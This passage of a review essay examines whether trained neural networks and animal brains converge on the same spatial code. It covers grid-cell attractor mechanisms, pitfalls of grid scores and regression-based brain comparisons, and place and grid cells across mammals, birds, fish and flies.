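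The two accounts differ slightly on what the grid-like units do. Schøyen and colleagues found them dispensable for path integration, while Chu and colleagues give them a role in both the integration and its output. Chu and colleagues also propose that the brain uses band cells upstream of grid cells, and they built a circuit model on this principle. If they are right, brains and trained networks may be more alike than the standard attractor account implies. However, the connections that Vollan and colleagues inferred run from conjunctive cells, which are themselves grid cells, to other grid cells. Band cells could also supply input, but these connections are not evidence that they do.

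### The case that trained networks use an attractor like the brain's

Sorscher and colleagues reached a different conclusion about their trained network, whose stable patterns of activity form a torus. They arranged its units on an imaginary sheet so that units with similarly placed lattices were neighbours. The connections of individual units showed no clear order on this sheet, but the average over all units had the excitatory centre and inhibitory surround of a hand-designed attractor network.

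To study updating, they calculated how a small velocity v would change the input to each unit i while the network was in a stable state. In the notation of the standard update, the change is

Δᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ sⱼ (Iⱼ · v).

Here Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i, Iⱼ contains the strengths of the velocity inputs to unit j, and sⱼ is how strongly unit j currently responds to a small change in its input. If the network sets negative activity to zero, sⱼ is 1 for active units and 0 for silent ones. Velocity therefore acts only through the units that are active at the current position, so fixed connections can push the bump correctly from different positions.

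In a hand-designed network, the outgoing connections fall into separate groups shifted in different directions. Sorscher and colleagues found no such groups in the trained network, where the units' connections had only random offsets centred on zero. Yet the combined effect of all the units excited the leading edge of each bump and suppressed the trailing edge, as in a hand-designed network. They conclude that trained networks generalise the known attractor models, with a mechanism that is visible only in the whole population.

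Their removal test also contradicts the band-cell account. They removed the units with either the highest or the lowest grid scores, left the output connections unchanged, and compared the network's estimated position with the true one. Removing the high-scoring units made the estimates significantly worse, while removing the low-scoring ones had little effect. They infer that the grid-like units form the core of the path integrator and that the irregular units help convert its activity into place-cell outputs.

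### Where the accounts conflict

Part of the disagreement may come from how Sorscher and colleagues measured performance. If grid-like units supply the network's position output, as Chu and colleagues report, removing them would corrupt that output even if band cells still tracked position correctly. Training a new decoder on the remaining units would show whether they still encoded position.

This does not explain why removing low-scoring units did so little harm. Band cells fire in stripes, which match themselves poorly after a 60-degree rotation, so they should have low grid scores. If band cells do the integrating, removing enough of them should disable the network. The network of Sorscher and colleagues may have had few band cells, or enough of them may have survived the removal. Pettersen and colleagues also ran a narrower test, because they cut velocity inputs instead of removing units,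 and a unit without velocity input can still help to hold the current position in memory.

The two accounts are more similar when they describe the whole population instead of single units. Sorscher and colleagues found three rings in their network's activity, which represent position along three directions 60 degrees apart. A hexagonal pattern is a sum of three waves, so shifting the pattern is the same as shifting each wave by the right amount. A network can have separate band cells for each wave or combine all three waves in grid-like units. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which units carry the waves and which units the network needs.

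Trained networks lack the brain's arrangement of conjunctive cells in both accounts. Dorrell and Whittington know of no report of it in a trained network. They conclude that brains and standard trained networks seem to use fundamentally different mechanisms, and that the difference remains unexplained. Sorscher and colleagues would probably dispute "fundamentally", because their network moves its bumps by the same collective push as the brain. But they agree that separate groups with shifted connections are missing.

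### How the mismatch affects the three views

A difference in mechanism counts most against the strict universality claim of Olah and colleagues, which requires analogous connections as well as analogous features. Mammals and trained networks can have similar rate maps, and even the same torus, without having analogous connections. The networks also differ from one another, since the model in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* path-integrates without grid-like units. A difference in mechanism does not affect the weaker claims of Huh and colleagues and of Wentworth and Lorell, which concern what a system represents and not how it updates the representation.

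The mismatch also supports the view that the resemblance comes from modellers' choices. If a network can track position without its grid-like units, those units may exist mainly to produce the output the modeller requested. Pettersen and colleagues' results limit this argument, because their networks developed grid-like units with no place-cell target. Path integration also aligns the lattices in these networks, so it can shape the grid-like units even when other units do most of the integrating.

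Those who believe that convergence depends on shared constraints can attribute the mismatch to differences in constraints. In a standard trained network, velocity can reach every unit directly, and one unit can excite some targets while inhibiting others. In the rat, direction signals seem to reach pure grid cells partly through a separate population of conjunctive cells. This explanation is plausible, but it could be given for any mismatch, since some constraint will always differ. To support it, researchers would have to predict which constraint produces conjunctive cells and then show that adding it to a network produces them. Models with a separate matrix for each movement cannot be used for this test because, as noted earlier, they cannot develop conjunctive cells.

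A trained network with conjunctive units would be strong evidence that networks and brains compute position in the same way, provided that the network used those units and nobody had built in the separate populations or their shifted connections. If the network did use them, silencing the units that prefer north, for example, should impair its tracking of northward movement more than its tracking of eastward movement. Finding such units across many architectures and training targets would revive the strict universality claim. If they appeared only after researchers added a particular biological constraint, that would support the view that convergence depends on shared constraints, including that one.

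## How much of the resemblance comes from the measures

Most claims that a network resembles a brain rest on a score, such as a grid score for one unit or a measure of how well a whole network predicts recorded neurons. A system that has little in common with a brain can also score well. Researchers can test how much of a match comes from the measure by applying it to something that should not match, such as a random map or an untrained network.

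### Random maps with high grid scores

Sorscher and colleagues compared the grid scores of units in Banino and colleagues' network with those of low-pass filtered noise maps. Filling each bin of the floor with a random number and then blurring the result produces a noise map with smooth patches in no particular arrangement. The units scored no higher than the noise maps.

Noise can score well because the grid score uses very little of the information in an autocorrelogram. An autocorrelogram looks the same when rotated 180 degrees, because shifting a copy of the map 20 cm north gives the same overlap with the original as shifting it 20 cm south. The correlation at 120 degrees equals the one at 60, and the correlation at 150 equals the one at 30, so the score depends on only three numbers, the correlations at 30, 60 and 90 degrees.

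The ring around the centre of an autocorrelogram is a sum of components with two, four, six or more evenly spaced peaks. The table shows how the simplest components correlate with rotated copies of themselves.

| Component of the ring | 30 degrees | 60 degrees | 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two peaks | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Four peaks | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Six peaks | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Equal mixture of all three | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

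A ring with only the six-peak component scores 1 − (−1) = 2. The equal mixture scores 0 − (−0.33) = 0.33, even though its correlation at 60 degrees is zero. This is above 0.3, a common threshold for calling a unit grid-like, and just below the 0.37 that Banino and colleagues used. Blurring matters because it weakens the components with many peaks. If the mixture also had equal shares of components with eight, ten and twelve peaks, all three correlations and the score would be zero. In a real noise map the shares are unequal, so some smooth maps score well above 0.33 by chance.

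Comparison with the shuffled rate maps used to set that threshold is also a test against chance. If shuffling breaks up the smooth transitions between patches, this test is easier to pass than a comparison with filtered noise, which keeps those transitions.

Sorscher and colleagues also compared the 25 most grid-like units from each network with the 25 most grid-like cells from each of two sets of brain recordings. Their simple recurrent network matched the recordings closely, and Banino and colleagues' network did not. This shows that the simple recurrent network can produce convincing lattices, but 25 units chosen for being grid-like are weak evidence about the thousands of others.

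Schaeffer and colleagues used filtered noise as a baseline in their own experiments. They varied the amount of blurring and, for comparisons with networks that had no negative activity, also set the noise's negative values to zero. Unlike networks trained on Gaussian targets, those trained on the most favourable difference of softmaxes had higher grid scores than the noise at most levels of blurring, especially among the highest-scoring units. The hexagonal tuning in these networks is therefore not an artefact of the grid score.

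### Predicting neurons from a network's units

Most entorhinal neurons do not fire in a regular lattice, so a grid score cannot show whether a network resembles the region as a whole. Regression can include all the neurons. For each recorded neuron, researchers look for a weighted sum of the network's rate maps that reproduces the neuron's own map. Nayebi and colleagues (2021) did this for 620 entorhinal cells from 12 mice that had foraged in a box one metre square. Schaeffer and colleagues later criticised the study.

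The researchers divided the floor into 400 bins, chose the weights using a random fifth of the bins, and tested the predictions on the rest. As a benchmark, they predicted the activity of each mouse's cells from that of the other mice's cells. Pairing each cell with its single most similar counterpart captured only about half of the variation, while weighted sums captured nearly all of it for most cells, including those with irregular firing patterns.

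The best artificial network, a recurrent network with learned gates, non-negative activity and place-cell targets, predicted the neural population about as well as recordings from the other mice did. Trained networks predicted it better than untrained ones with the same architecture, and a simpler model made up mainly of grid-like units predicted it poorly. Sorscher and colleagues also list a better fit to neural responses as one of the main advantages of trained networks over hand-designed models.

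Schaeffer and colleagues were puzzled that these networks predicted mouse neurons almost perfectly, because in their own experiments, networks with the same kind of target had few grid-like units and only one module. They suggested that some networks score well simply because their units supply a richer set of signals to combine.

They measured this richness with the participation ratio, also called the effective dimension. A population's activity varies by different amounts along different perpendicular directions in activity space. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along its principal axes, the participation ratio is

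(Σ λᵣ)² / Σ λᵣ².

Variances of (1, 1, 1, 1) give 4² / 4 = 4, because the activity spreads evenly over four directions. Variances of (4, 1, 1, 0) give 6² / 18 = 2, because the activity varies in three directions but one of them dominates.

An idealised grid module has a low participation ratio however many cells it contains. If each rate map is a sum of the same three waves, every map is a mixture of three sines and three cosines, and the ratio is at most 6. Weighted sums of these maps can reproduce the map of any other cell in the module, but not that of a border cell. Adding units with irregular maps raises the ratio and improves the predictions, whether or not those units do anything that entorhinal neurons do. This may partly explain why the model with mostly grid-like units did so badly.

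Schaeffer and colleagues trained the five architectures that Nayebi and colleagues had used and compared each one's participation ratio with its published score. Architectures with higher ratios had higher scores. Five architectures are too few to establish a general relationship, and Schaeffer and colleagues cautioned that the correlation was not yet strong evidence.

Studies of other senses support this finding. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Elmoznino and Bonner found a similar relationship when comparing vision networks with the visual cortex of macaques, and that Tuckute and colleagues found one when comparing audio networks with brain scans of people listening to sounds. In all three cases, the score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the effective dimension, so doubling the dimension from 10 to 20 would add about as much to the score as doubling it from 100 to 200.

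A high dimension is not enough for a good score, because the signals also have to vary in the same ways as the neurons. Canatar and colleagues (2023) formalised both requirements in a theory of when regression succeeds. The theory does not require the network and the brain to share a mechanism. In a more direct test, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) included the correct network among the candidates and concluded that regression identifies it poorly.

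The regression score also depends very little on the tuning of single units. Rotating the activity space scrambles the rate maps but does not change the set of possible weighted sums. The version of regression that worked best for most mouse neurons penalised the sum of the squared weights, which a rotation does not change either. A network with hexagonal units and a rotated copy with none would therefore get the same score. A high score is evidence about the geometry of the population's activity, but it does not show how individual units respond or how the network updates its estimate of position.

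Nayebi and colleagues divided the floor into bins and chose the ones for fitting at random, which made the test even easier. A test bin away from the walls had about an 83% chance of touching at least one bin used for fitting. They had also smoothed the neural maps, so part of the score may reflect how well a network's units fill small gaps in a smooth map. This cannot explain the whole score, because control models based on artificial place cells, which are also smooth, captured only about half as much of the variation as the best network.

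Nayebi and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They were not convinced that the entorhinal cortex is simply a network of the kind that scored best, and they suspected that the existing recordings were too easy to match. They recommended recording from mice in more complex surroundings, where fewer wrong models would fit. They also tested their best network under new conditions. After training in a larger box, it captured 90% of the explainable variation in the original recordings and 82% in mice running on a virtual track.

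They also compared the distribution of grid scores in each network with the distribution in the mice, which requires no fitting. Only their best network's distribution was statistically indistinguishable from that of the mice. For most architectures, however, the untrained version matched the mice better than the trained one, so a realistic mix of high and low grid scores is poor evidence that a network has learned to navigate as a mouse does.

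A regression score can mislead even when the predictions are accurate, as research on vision shows. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) examined a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict the activity of neurons involved in recognising objects, and found that much of the score came from the backgrounds of the pictures. In *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About the Brain?*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024) argue that by selecting models for their scores, researchers have mostly rediscovered general properties of linear regression. This is a fair warning against ranking models by this score alone, but it is too sweeping for the mouse study, in which trained networks outperformed untrained ones.

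### Spatial tuning without a spatial task

Researchers often classify a unit by its tuning and assume it helps the system navigate. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love tested this assumption on networks designed to recognise objects. They placed a simulated camera at 289 positions in a virtual laboratory, took 24 views at each position, and fed the images to several networks. Some had learned to recognise objects in photographs, and others had random weights.

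The researchers fitted linear decoders to the networks' activity at 30% of the positions. At the remaining positions, the decoders estimated the camera's location, heading and distance from the nearest wall far better than chance, even when the network was untrained. Many units also met published criteria for place cells, head direction cells or border cells, and most units had mixed tuning.

A simple explanation for these results is that the view changes gradually as the camera moves, so a unit that computes almost any smooth function of the image will have a smooth rate map. Some of these maps will contain a compact patch by chance, as filtered noise does. The criteria were also loose, since a patch covering anything from 10 pixels to half of the enclosure counted as a place field.

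Luo and colleagues then removed the units with the strongest spatial tuning and fitted new decoders to the rest. Accuracy hardly fell, much as when they removed the same number of units at random. It fell more when they removed the units with the largest decoder weights, but some spatial information remained. They conclude that spatial cell types may be by-products of any sufficiently complex system, with no special role in navigation.

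Three reviewers, whose comments *eLife* published with the paper, explain why this conclusion goes too far. Most of the place-like units also depended on the camera's heading, and their tuning was weaker than that of real place cells. Spatial cells in rodents often keep their tuning in the dark, while a network that receives only images would lose it. When experimenters move a landmark, the preferred directions of head direction cells rotate together, including those that point away from the landmark, which would not happen if the cells responded independently to visual features. One reviewer also pointed out that decoding position is not the same as navigating, so the removal test does not show whether a navigating animal needs these cells.

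Luo and colleagues replied that they had not proposed a model of the brain. They consider their networks null models, meaning baselines that real cells must outperform before researchers can claim they are specialised. The networks are valuable as baselines, but to show that real place cells are by-products, researchers would have to measure those cells in the same way and find that they do no better than the networks. Luo and colleagues did not make this comparison, and the experiments in darkness suggest that real cells would do better.

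The baseline weakens some of the evidence from untaught agents. Gornet and Thomson's image predictor developed compact patches of activity, but its input images also changed gradually along a path. Running the same images through an untrained copy of the network would show how many of those patches came from learning. The blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues are less open to this objection, because they received no images and the researchers had already compared them with an untrained network.

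Hexagonal lattices are harder to dismiss in this way. Luo and colleagues did not report any, as one reviewer noted, so their study is not evidence that every complex network produces lattices. But a lattice need not come from a mechanism that evolved for navigation. Mok and Love (2019), in *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells*, applied a general algorithm for learning concepts to spatial tasks and obtained place-like and grid-like patterns. They attribute these patterns to animals sampling the floor of a box fairly evenly. When they applied the algorithm to conceptual tasks, where examples are sparser and can vary in more dimensions, it produced different representations.

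*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) makes a stronger claim. It reports grid-like activity in networks that classify images. The images were handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. The t-SNE algorithm arranged them on a plane, with similar images close together. The researchers then covered the plane with 256 artificial place cells and trained a network to output the place-cell activity for each image's position.

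This task is effectively spatial, because the training target is a place code for a two-dimensional surface. Similar images lie close together on that surface, so any unit that responds to a visual feature will tend to be active in patches, the same problem that gradually changing views create in Luo and colleagues' laboratory. Li and colleagues found such patches, which they concede do not form typical hexagonal grids. Filtered noise would also produce patches without a lattice, so the result does not support their conclusion that grid cells are a universal representation.

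Their navigation experiments, however, fit the view that modellers' choices produce the resemblance, as do the large parameter sweeps. In a network like the one Banino and colleagues used, hexagonal patterns appeared only when training made small, tightly limited adjustments, and faster training produced four-sided patterns. When the artificial place cells covered only part of the room, the network still learned its task well but formed no clear lattice.

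### What a convincing comparison would include

A score is informative only relative to a floor, which is the score a suitable control achieves, and a ceiling, which is how well one animal matches another. If the floor is half of the explainable variation, roughly as in the mouse study, a network that captures 90% is four fifths of the way from the floor to the ceiling, and one that captures 55% is a tenth of the way.

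A control has to share every property that could raise a network's score even if the network doesn't resemble the brain. For grid scores, the control is noise with the same smoothness and the same limits on negative activity, and the comparison has to include all units, not only the best-scoring ones. For regression, the control is a set of rival networks with similar participation ratios. For claims about spatial tuning, it is an untrained network that receives the same inputs.

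Researchers must also decide how flexibly to map a network onto a brain. According to *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), one-to-one matching is likely to fail because individuals differ, but linear regression may be too flexible to tell the right mechanism from a wrong one. Grid cells allow a stricter test because the lattices in a module shift and rotate together when an animal enters a new environment. Researchers could fit the regression weights in one room and keep them fixed in the next, allowing only one shift and rotation for the whole module. If a network fits well only because it has a rich set of signals, its predictions should get much worse in the second room.

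Several kinds of test are necessary because a network can succeed on one and fail on another. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) reports that vision networks' scores for matching neurons correlate only weakly, and sometimes negatively, with their scores for matching behaviour. Wang, Prince and colleagues (*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, 2026) found that a network can predict the activity of visual neurons well and still work poorly for designing images that control it. In navigation, the corresponding test is to change the conditions, such as by turning off the lights or adding walls, and check whether the network's activity changes as the animal's does.

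Researchers should also test the measure on a case where they know the answer. They could treat a hand-designed attractor network as if it were the brain, record from some of its units, and use the measure to find which of several candidate models matches it best. The candidates would include another attractor network and a trained network that relies on band cells. If the measure cannot distinguish these two, a high score on mouse recordings cannot show which of them the mouse brain resembles.

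## Whether animals converge on the same spatial code

Trained networks are a limited test of universality because researchers choose the networks' tasks and constraints. Animals offer another test, because species whose navigation systems evolved separately should share a code if capable navigators converge on one. But two species can also share a code because their common ancestor had it, so comparing them is only informative if researchers know how they are related.

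### Grid cells in bats, monkeys and humans

Most grid cell recordings come from rats and mice. *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists evidence from three other groups of mammals. Yartsev and colleagues (2011) found grid cells in fruit bats crawling over a flat surface. The bats lacked the continuous theta rhythm, an oscillation of about eight cycles per second that accompanies movement in rats, so the grid pattern doesn't seem to depend on that rhythm.

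Killian and colleagues (2012) recorded from the entorhinal cortex of monkeys that looked at pictures with their heads held still. Some cells fired when the monkey's gaze landed on any of several points that formed a lattice across the picture. A grid code can therefore represent where an animal is looking as well as where it is.

One of the two kinds of human evidence is direct recording from single neurons. Jacobs et al. and Nadasdy et al. recorded from patients with implanted electrodes as they explored virtual environments, and found grid patterns in the entorhinal cortex and in the cingulate cortex, which is further forward in the brain. However, the patients moved only on a screen.

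The other evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen across volumes that each contain many thousands of neurons. It cannot show where a single cell fires. Researchers instead test whether the signal depends on the direction of movement, θ, according to

s(θ) = a + b cos(6(θ − φ)).

If b is positive, the signal peaks in six directions 60 degrees apart. Researchers estimate the angle φ, the presumed orientation of the grid, from one part of the data and test it on another.

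Inferring grid cells from this signal requires a further assumption. The cells in a module have evenly spread phases, so as some fall silent others become active, and their total activity is nearly the same whichever way the person moves. A six-fold signal therefore requires something besides pure grid cells that favours six directions, such as conjunctive cells whose preferred headings line up with the lattice. The imaging results are consistent with human grid cells, but the single-neuron recordings are much better evidence for them.

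### Why mammals are not independent cases

Rodents, bats, monkeys and humans all inherited an entorhinal cortex from a common ancestor that lived roughly 100 million years ago. The simplest explanation is that grid cells evolved once, before these lineages separated. Even if grid cells had evolved later, monkeys and humans would probably not be independent examples of convergence, because their common ancestor is much more recent.

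This greatly reduces the weight of the evidence. Suppose each lineage has a 1 in 10 chance of evolving a lattice through some accident of its wiring. The chance of four independent accidents would be 1 in 10,000, so four independent origins would strongly suggest a more general cause. But if the lineages inherited the lattice from a common ancestor, only one accident is needed, and the chance of that is 1 in 10.

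The lattice has persisted in mammals with very different senses and ways of moving. Natural selection may have preserved it because it is useful, or it may be hard to lose without disrupting the rest of the circuit.

Different regions of one brain are not independent cases either. *Evidence of spatial periodic firing in the subiculum of mice* (Abad-Perez, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) reports periodic firing in a region next to the hippocampus. Long, Zhang and colleagues report grid patterns in parts of the rat cortex that process touch and vision. Chen and colleagues, including two of the researchers behind that finding, note that the patterns persisted after whisker trimming and in darkness. They take this as a sign that the cells are robust and independent of sensory input, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that the cells receive their pattern from the entorhinal cortex.

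### Place cells without lattices in birds

Birds provide a more independent comparison. Neuroscientist Hannah Payne says in an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2024), *Could food-caching birds help elucidate memory formation?*, that birds and mammals have evolved separately for 300 million years. Payne and colleagues (2021) found place cells in tufted titmice, which hide food and retrieve it months later. *Brain Region Draws Map for Food-Caching Birds*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, reports that cells in the same region also fired during sleep in brief bursts called sharp-wave ripples, which researchers had seen in mammals but never in birds.

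Place cells are more common in some birds than in others. *Spatial cognition and the avian hippocampus* cites recordings of them in zebra finches and flying barn owls. In pigeons, however, *Neural Substrates of Homing Pigeon Spatial Navigation* classifies only 7.5% of location-sensitive cells as true place cells, though it cautions that few recordings have covered the layers where such cells are most likely to be. *The Map's Design* (Olynik-McLaughlin and Marrone, 2025) reports that the front of the hippocampus has about a third more place cells in titmice, which store food, than in zebra finches, which do not. Titmice may have more because they need to remember many locations, but the two species differ in too many other ways for this comparison to establish that.

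Birds have no layered cortex, so Applegate, Gutnichenko and colleagues (2023), in *An entorhinal-like region in food-caching birds*, had to find an equivalent of the entorhinal cortex before they could look for grid cells. They injected tracers into the hippocampus of chickadees and found that its largest input came from a neighbouring region, with the connections between the two arranged much as they are in rats. They then imaged the activity of 1,270 cells in the front part of this region in four titmice, close relatives of chickadees, as the birds foraged on the floor of an arena similar in size to those in which rodent grid cells fire in lattices.

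The region had much in common with its mammalian counterpart. About a third of the cells were tuned to head direction, and a fifth of the spatially tuned cells were border cells. Of the 405 spatially tuned cells, 258 had more than one firing field, whereas most in the titmouse hippocampus had only one. But none passed the standard test for a hexagonal lattice. Applegate and colleagues call them "grid-like" because some had more evenly spaced fields than expected by chance.

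This is fairly strong evidence that lattices are absent or rare there, because the sample was large and many cells had three or more fields. But it comes from only one region in one species, under one set of conditions. The count of 1,270 probably includes some cells more than once, since the researchers recorded on several days.

The absence of lattices is awkward for universality because a bird that remembers thousands of hiding places is a capable navigator, and it seems to manage without them. The view that convergence depends on shared constraints can accommodate this result if the birds' constraints differ. Dorrell and Whittington calculated that when a small population has to distinguish many positions, the optimal code should have lattices if it must support path integration and irregularly scattered fields if it need not. Titmice would fit this pattern if they found their caches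 mainly by sight and this region did not integrate their movements. This explanation is after the fact, but it is testable. If the region does not integrate movement, its firing fields should become unreliable soon after the lights go out.

Applegate and colleagues suggest other explanations, including differences in how excitatory and inhibitory neurons connect. They also note that some models link the arrangement of fields to how an animal moves, and titmice hop while rodents walk.

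### Codes for gaze

When a chickadee looks at a distant location, many of the place cells for that location fire as if the bird were there. Monkeys share this feature, but researchers have not found it in rats. In *Remote activation of place codes by gaze in a highly visual animal*, researchers tracked chickadees' heads as the birds looked from a central perch towards four surrounding sites and then dashed to one. The Transmitter's *Gazing at a location from afar activates place cells in chickadees* reports that 75% of the place cells also responded while the birds stayed in place and moved only their heads. Among cells that preferred a single gaze target, 95% preferred the same site when the bird went there.

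Monkeys are more closely related to rats than to chickadees, so ancestry alone does not predict this pattern. Olynik-McLaughlin and Marrone suggest that it results from differences in eyesight. Primates and many birds can identify distant landmarks, while rats have poor visual acuity and no fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. The Umwelt hypothesis of Bosch and colleagues predicts this kind of systematic difference.

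We can't tell from the family tree whether the code evolved twice, because separate origins in birds and primates would require two evolutionary changes, and so would a single early origin followed by a loss in rodents. Either way, the code would be present in animals with sharp vision and absent in rodents, which lack it. But rats may have such cells that researchers have missed, because it is hard to tell where an animal without a fovea is looking.

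### Fish and flies

The common ancestor of fish and mammals lived about 450 million years ago. In *A population code for spatial representation in the zebrafish telencephalon*, Yang, Mammen and colleagues (2024) imaged almost the whole brain of week-old zebrafish while the fish swam in a 50 mm by 25 mm chamber. The researchers identified about 1,081 place cells per fish. On average, 69% of these were in the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, which contained only 8% of the recorded neurons.

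These cells use information about the fish's own movement as well as what it sees. Their firing fields stayed in place when the researchers turned off the white light or hid the landmarks, although a small spot of blue light, needed for imaging, remained on the fish's head. When the researchers rotated the walls 180 degrees around the fish, most of the map stayed where it was. This suggests that the fish relied more on path integration than on the landmarks.

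Zebrafish thus appear to combine place cells with path integration, and Yang and colleagues report no lattices. This too agrees with Dorrell and Whittington's calculations, in which place cells are the best code if there are more neurons than positions. The chamber has only 50 positions if it is divided into squares 5 mm wide, roughly the precision with which the researchers could decode a fish's location. But the agreement is weak evidence, because a rat in a laboratory box also has enough neurons for a place code and still has grid cells.

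Goldfish may represent position in another way. *Boundary vector cells in the goldfish central telencephalon encode spatial information* (Cohen, Vinepinsky and colleagues, 2023) reports recordings of 123 cells from 15 fish. In 35 of the cells, firing changed gradually with the fish's distance from a boundary in a particular direction, such as the left wall or the bottom of the tank. When the researchers added a shelf, a cell tuned to the bottom also fired just above the shelf. Similar cells exist in rats. Earlier recordings from another part of the goldfish telencephalon had shown no place fields.

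One cell tuned to the left wall and another tuned to the bottom can together specify a fish's position in a flat tank, like a pair of coordinates. If goldfish rely on such cells, they represent position, as zebrafish do, in a different format. But Yang and colleagues point out that electrode recordings in freely moving adult fish have sampled under 1% of the cells in the telencephalon, so goldfish may also have undiscovered place cells.

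The best evidence that distant lineages can share a mechanism comes from the fruit fly, whose ancestors separated from those of vertebrates more than 500 million years ago. The ring attractor that theorists proposed for head direction in the 1990s works much like the attractor model of grid cells. According to Dorrell and Whittington, cells that respond to both heading and turning fill the role of the grid cell model's conjunctive cells by pushing the bump of activity around the ring. Kim and colleagues (2017) tested the ring attractor model in flies by using light to create an artificial bump. The original bump disappeared and the circuit maintained the new one, as a ring attractor should.

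Any code that distinguishes headings smoothly will trace a loop in the activity, so the loop does not identify the mechanism, just as the torus does not. The circuit that maintains and shifts the bump is more informative, and the theory came before the experiment. But heading is easier to represent than position, because a ring covers every possible heading, while a position code must either have a limited range or repeat.

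Path integration does not always require a map. Olynik-McLaughlin and Marrone describe desert ants that return straight to the nest after winding trips of more than 1,000 metres. An ant that only has to get home can keep a running total of its direction and distance from the nest, without a separate code for every location it has passed. The need to tell positions apart favours having several grid modules, but this ant does not have that need.

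### Irregular and distorted grids in mammals

Even in mammals, grid cells do more than fire in a regular lattice. A hexagonal lattice is the densest arrangement of equal circles on a flat surface. In three dimensions, infinitely many arrangements of equal spheres share the maximum density, because tightly packed layers can be stacked in different ways. Theories based on efficient packing therefore make less definite predictions for animals that fly or climb.

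Two studies from 2021 found no overall lattice in three dimensions. Grieves and colleagues recorded from rats climbing through a cubic frame. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Animals Map 3D Spaces Surprises Brain Researchers* (2021), the firing fields seemed to be scattered at random. Ginosar, Aljadeff and colleagues recorded from bats flying freely around a large room (*Locally ordered representation of 3D space in the entorhinal cortex*, 2021). The bats' cells had several fields, with fairly regular distances between neighbouring fields but no pattern that extended through the room.

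*A Two-Dimensional Grid-Cell Code for Three-Dimensional Navigation in Freely Flying Bats* (Qi and Yartsev, 2026) suggests that flying bats do have a lattice, but a two-dimensional one. Individual flight paths lay close to flat planes, both in the wild and in the laboratory. During structured flights, grid cells fired periodically, and a hexagonal lattice on the plane of motion described their firing well. The joint activity of cells in the same module also showed signs of a torus.

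The two results for bats may be compatible. If a bat flies along planes at different angles and the firing fields form a separate lattice on each plane, a map that combines all the flights could have evenly spaced neighbouring fields without any overall order. The climbing rats may differ because a cubic frame does not confine them to planes. Movement also affects place cells in such a frame. Olynik-McLaughlin and Marrone report that when experimenters tilted the frame, the rats' hippocampus represented the direction of easier movement more finely.

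In mammals, the torus seems more constant than the lattice. On the wheel-shaped track used by Gardner and colleagues, walls distorted the rats' lattices but left the torus intact. The torus also appears to be present in flying bats, which could mean that mammals inherited a two-dimensional circuit and apply it to whatever surface they move along. Shared constraints could also explain it, because the bats' flight paths are nearly two-dimensional.

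Chen and colleagues cite studies by Boccara and colleagues and by Butler and colleagues in which the firing of rodent grid cells also reflected the location of rewards or goals. Huber (2025), in *A memory model of rodent spatial navigation*, proposes that an exact hexagonal grid is the exception. In this model, grid patterns are a by-product of the hippocampus storing memories that are equally different from one another, and the patterns become precise only when the animal explores a large surface without landmarks or objects. The standard laboratory arena fits that description, so grid cells may be less regular elsewhere than in the recordings that made them famous.

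### Grid-like signals for sounds and concepts

Grid cells may also represent variables other than location. Aronov and colleagues (2017) trained rats to change the pitch of a sound with a joystick. Cells in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex fired at particular pitches, and some of the entorhinal cells also fired as grid cells when the rats foraged in an arena. The same neurons can therefore serve both tasks, but the experiment could not show a hexagonal code for sound because pitch varied along only one dimension.

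Constantinescu and colleagues (2016) used two dimensions, the neck length and leg length of a bird in a drawing. People in an fMRI scanner imagined these lengths changing. Each combination of lengths was a point on a plane, and each change was a movement across it. The signal in the entorhinal and prefrontal cortex showed the six-fold pattern as the direction of this movement varied. Chen and colleagues list similar reports for smells, social hierarchies and newly learned words.

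All the fMRI studies have to infer grid cells from a six-fold signal, and some experimental designs add a second problem. The word experiment used nine objects that differed in size and in the pitch of a sound. Suppose such objects form a three-by-three square and people compare every pair equally often. Half of the 72 ordered comparisons then run along either the size axis or the pitch axis. A brain region that responds more to changes in size than in pitch would produce a two-fold signal, cos 2θ. Over these 72 comparisons, that signal has a correlation of 0.59 with a six-fold signal aligned to the size axis. Researchers can guard against mistaking one for the other by testing other symmetries and checking that the estimated orientation φ differs between people.

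The researchers also chose two continuous dimensions and taught them to the participants, so a positive result does not show that people represent concepts this way unprompted. Mok and Love's model gives a reason to doubt that they do, because it produced grid patterns in evenly sampled rooms but different patterns in conceptual tasks. Recordings of single neurons that fire in a lattice across an abstract space would be much stronger evidence than the imaging.

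Another reason for caution is that the human hippocampus may be unusual in how it handles concepts. *Neurons in the Hippocampus of Crows Lack Responses to Non-spatial Abstract Categories* notes that 12% and 15% of hippocampal cells responded to categories in two human studies, while researchers have found no such cells in the hippocampus of crows or non-human mammals. This does not contradict the fMRI results, because categories are not continuous dimensions.

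### Inheritance, shared constraints or a universal code

The table compares lineages by how long ago they separated from the one that led to rats.

| Animals | Approximate separation from rats | Spatial codes found | Hexagonal lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bats, monkeys, humans | 100 million years | Grid cells and other spatial cells | Yes |
| Titmice | 300 million years | Place, border and head direction cells, cells with scattered fields | Tested and not found |
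| Zebrafish | 450 million years | Place cells | None reported |
| Goldfish | 450 million years | Boundary vector cells | None reported |
| Fruit flies | More than 500 million years | Ring attractor for heading | Not applicable to heading |

Inheritance is the simplest explanation for the distribution of hexagonal lattices, since every clear example comes from a mammal. Place cells are more widespread, but they may also be inherited. *Distance estimation in the goldfish (Carassius auratus)* cites the proposal that the ancestors of mammals, birds and reptiles already had a circuit like the hippocampal formation. Applegate and colleagues add that birds and mammals share patterns of gene activity across the hippocampus. They consider it equally possible that similar demands produced the entorhinal-like activity in birds, or that it arises in any network connected to a hippocampus in this way.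 These explanations could all be partly true.

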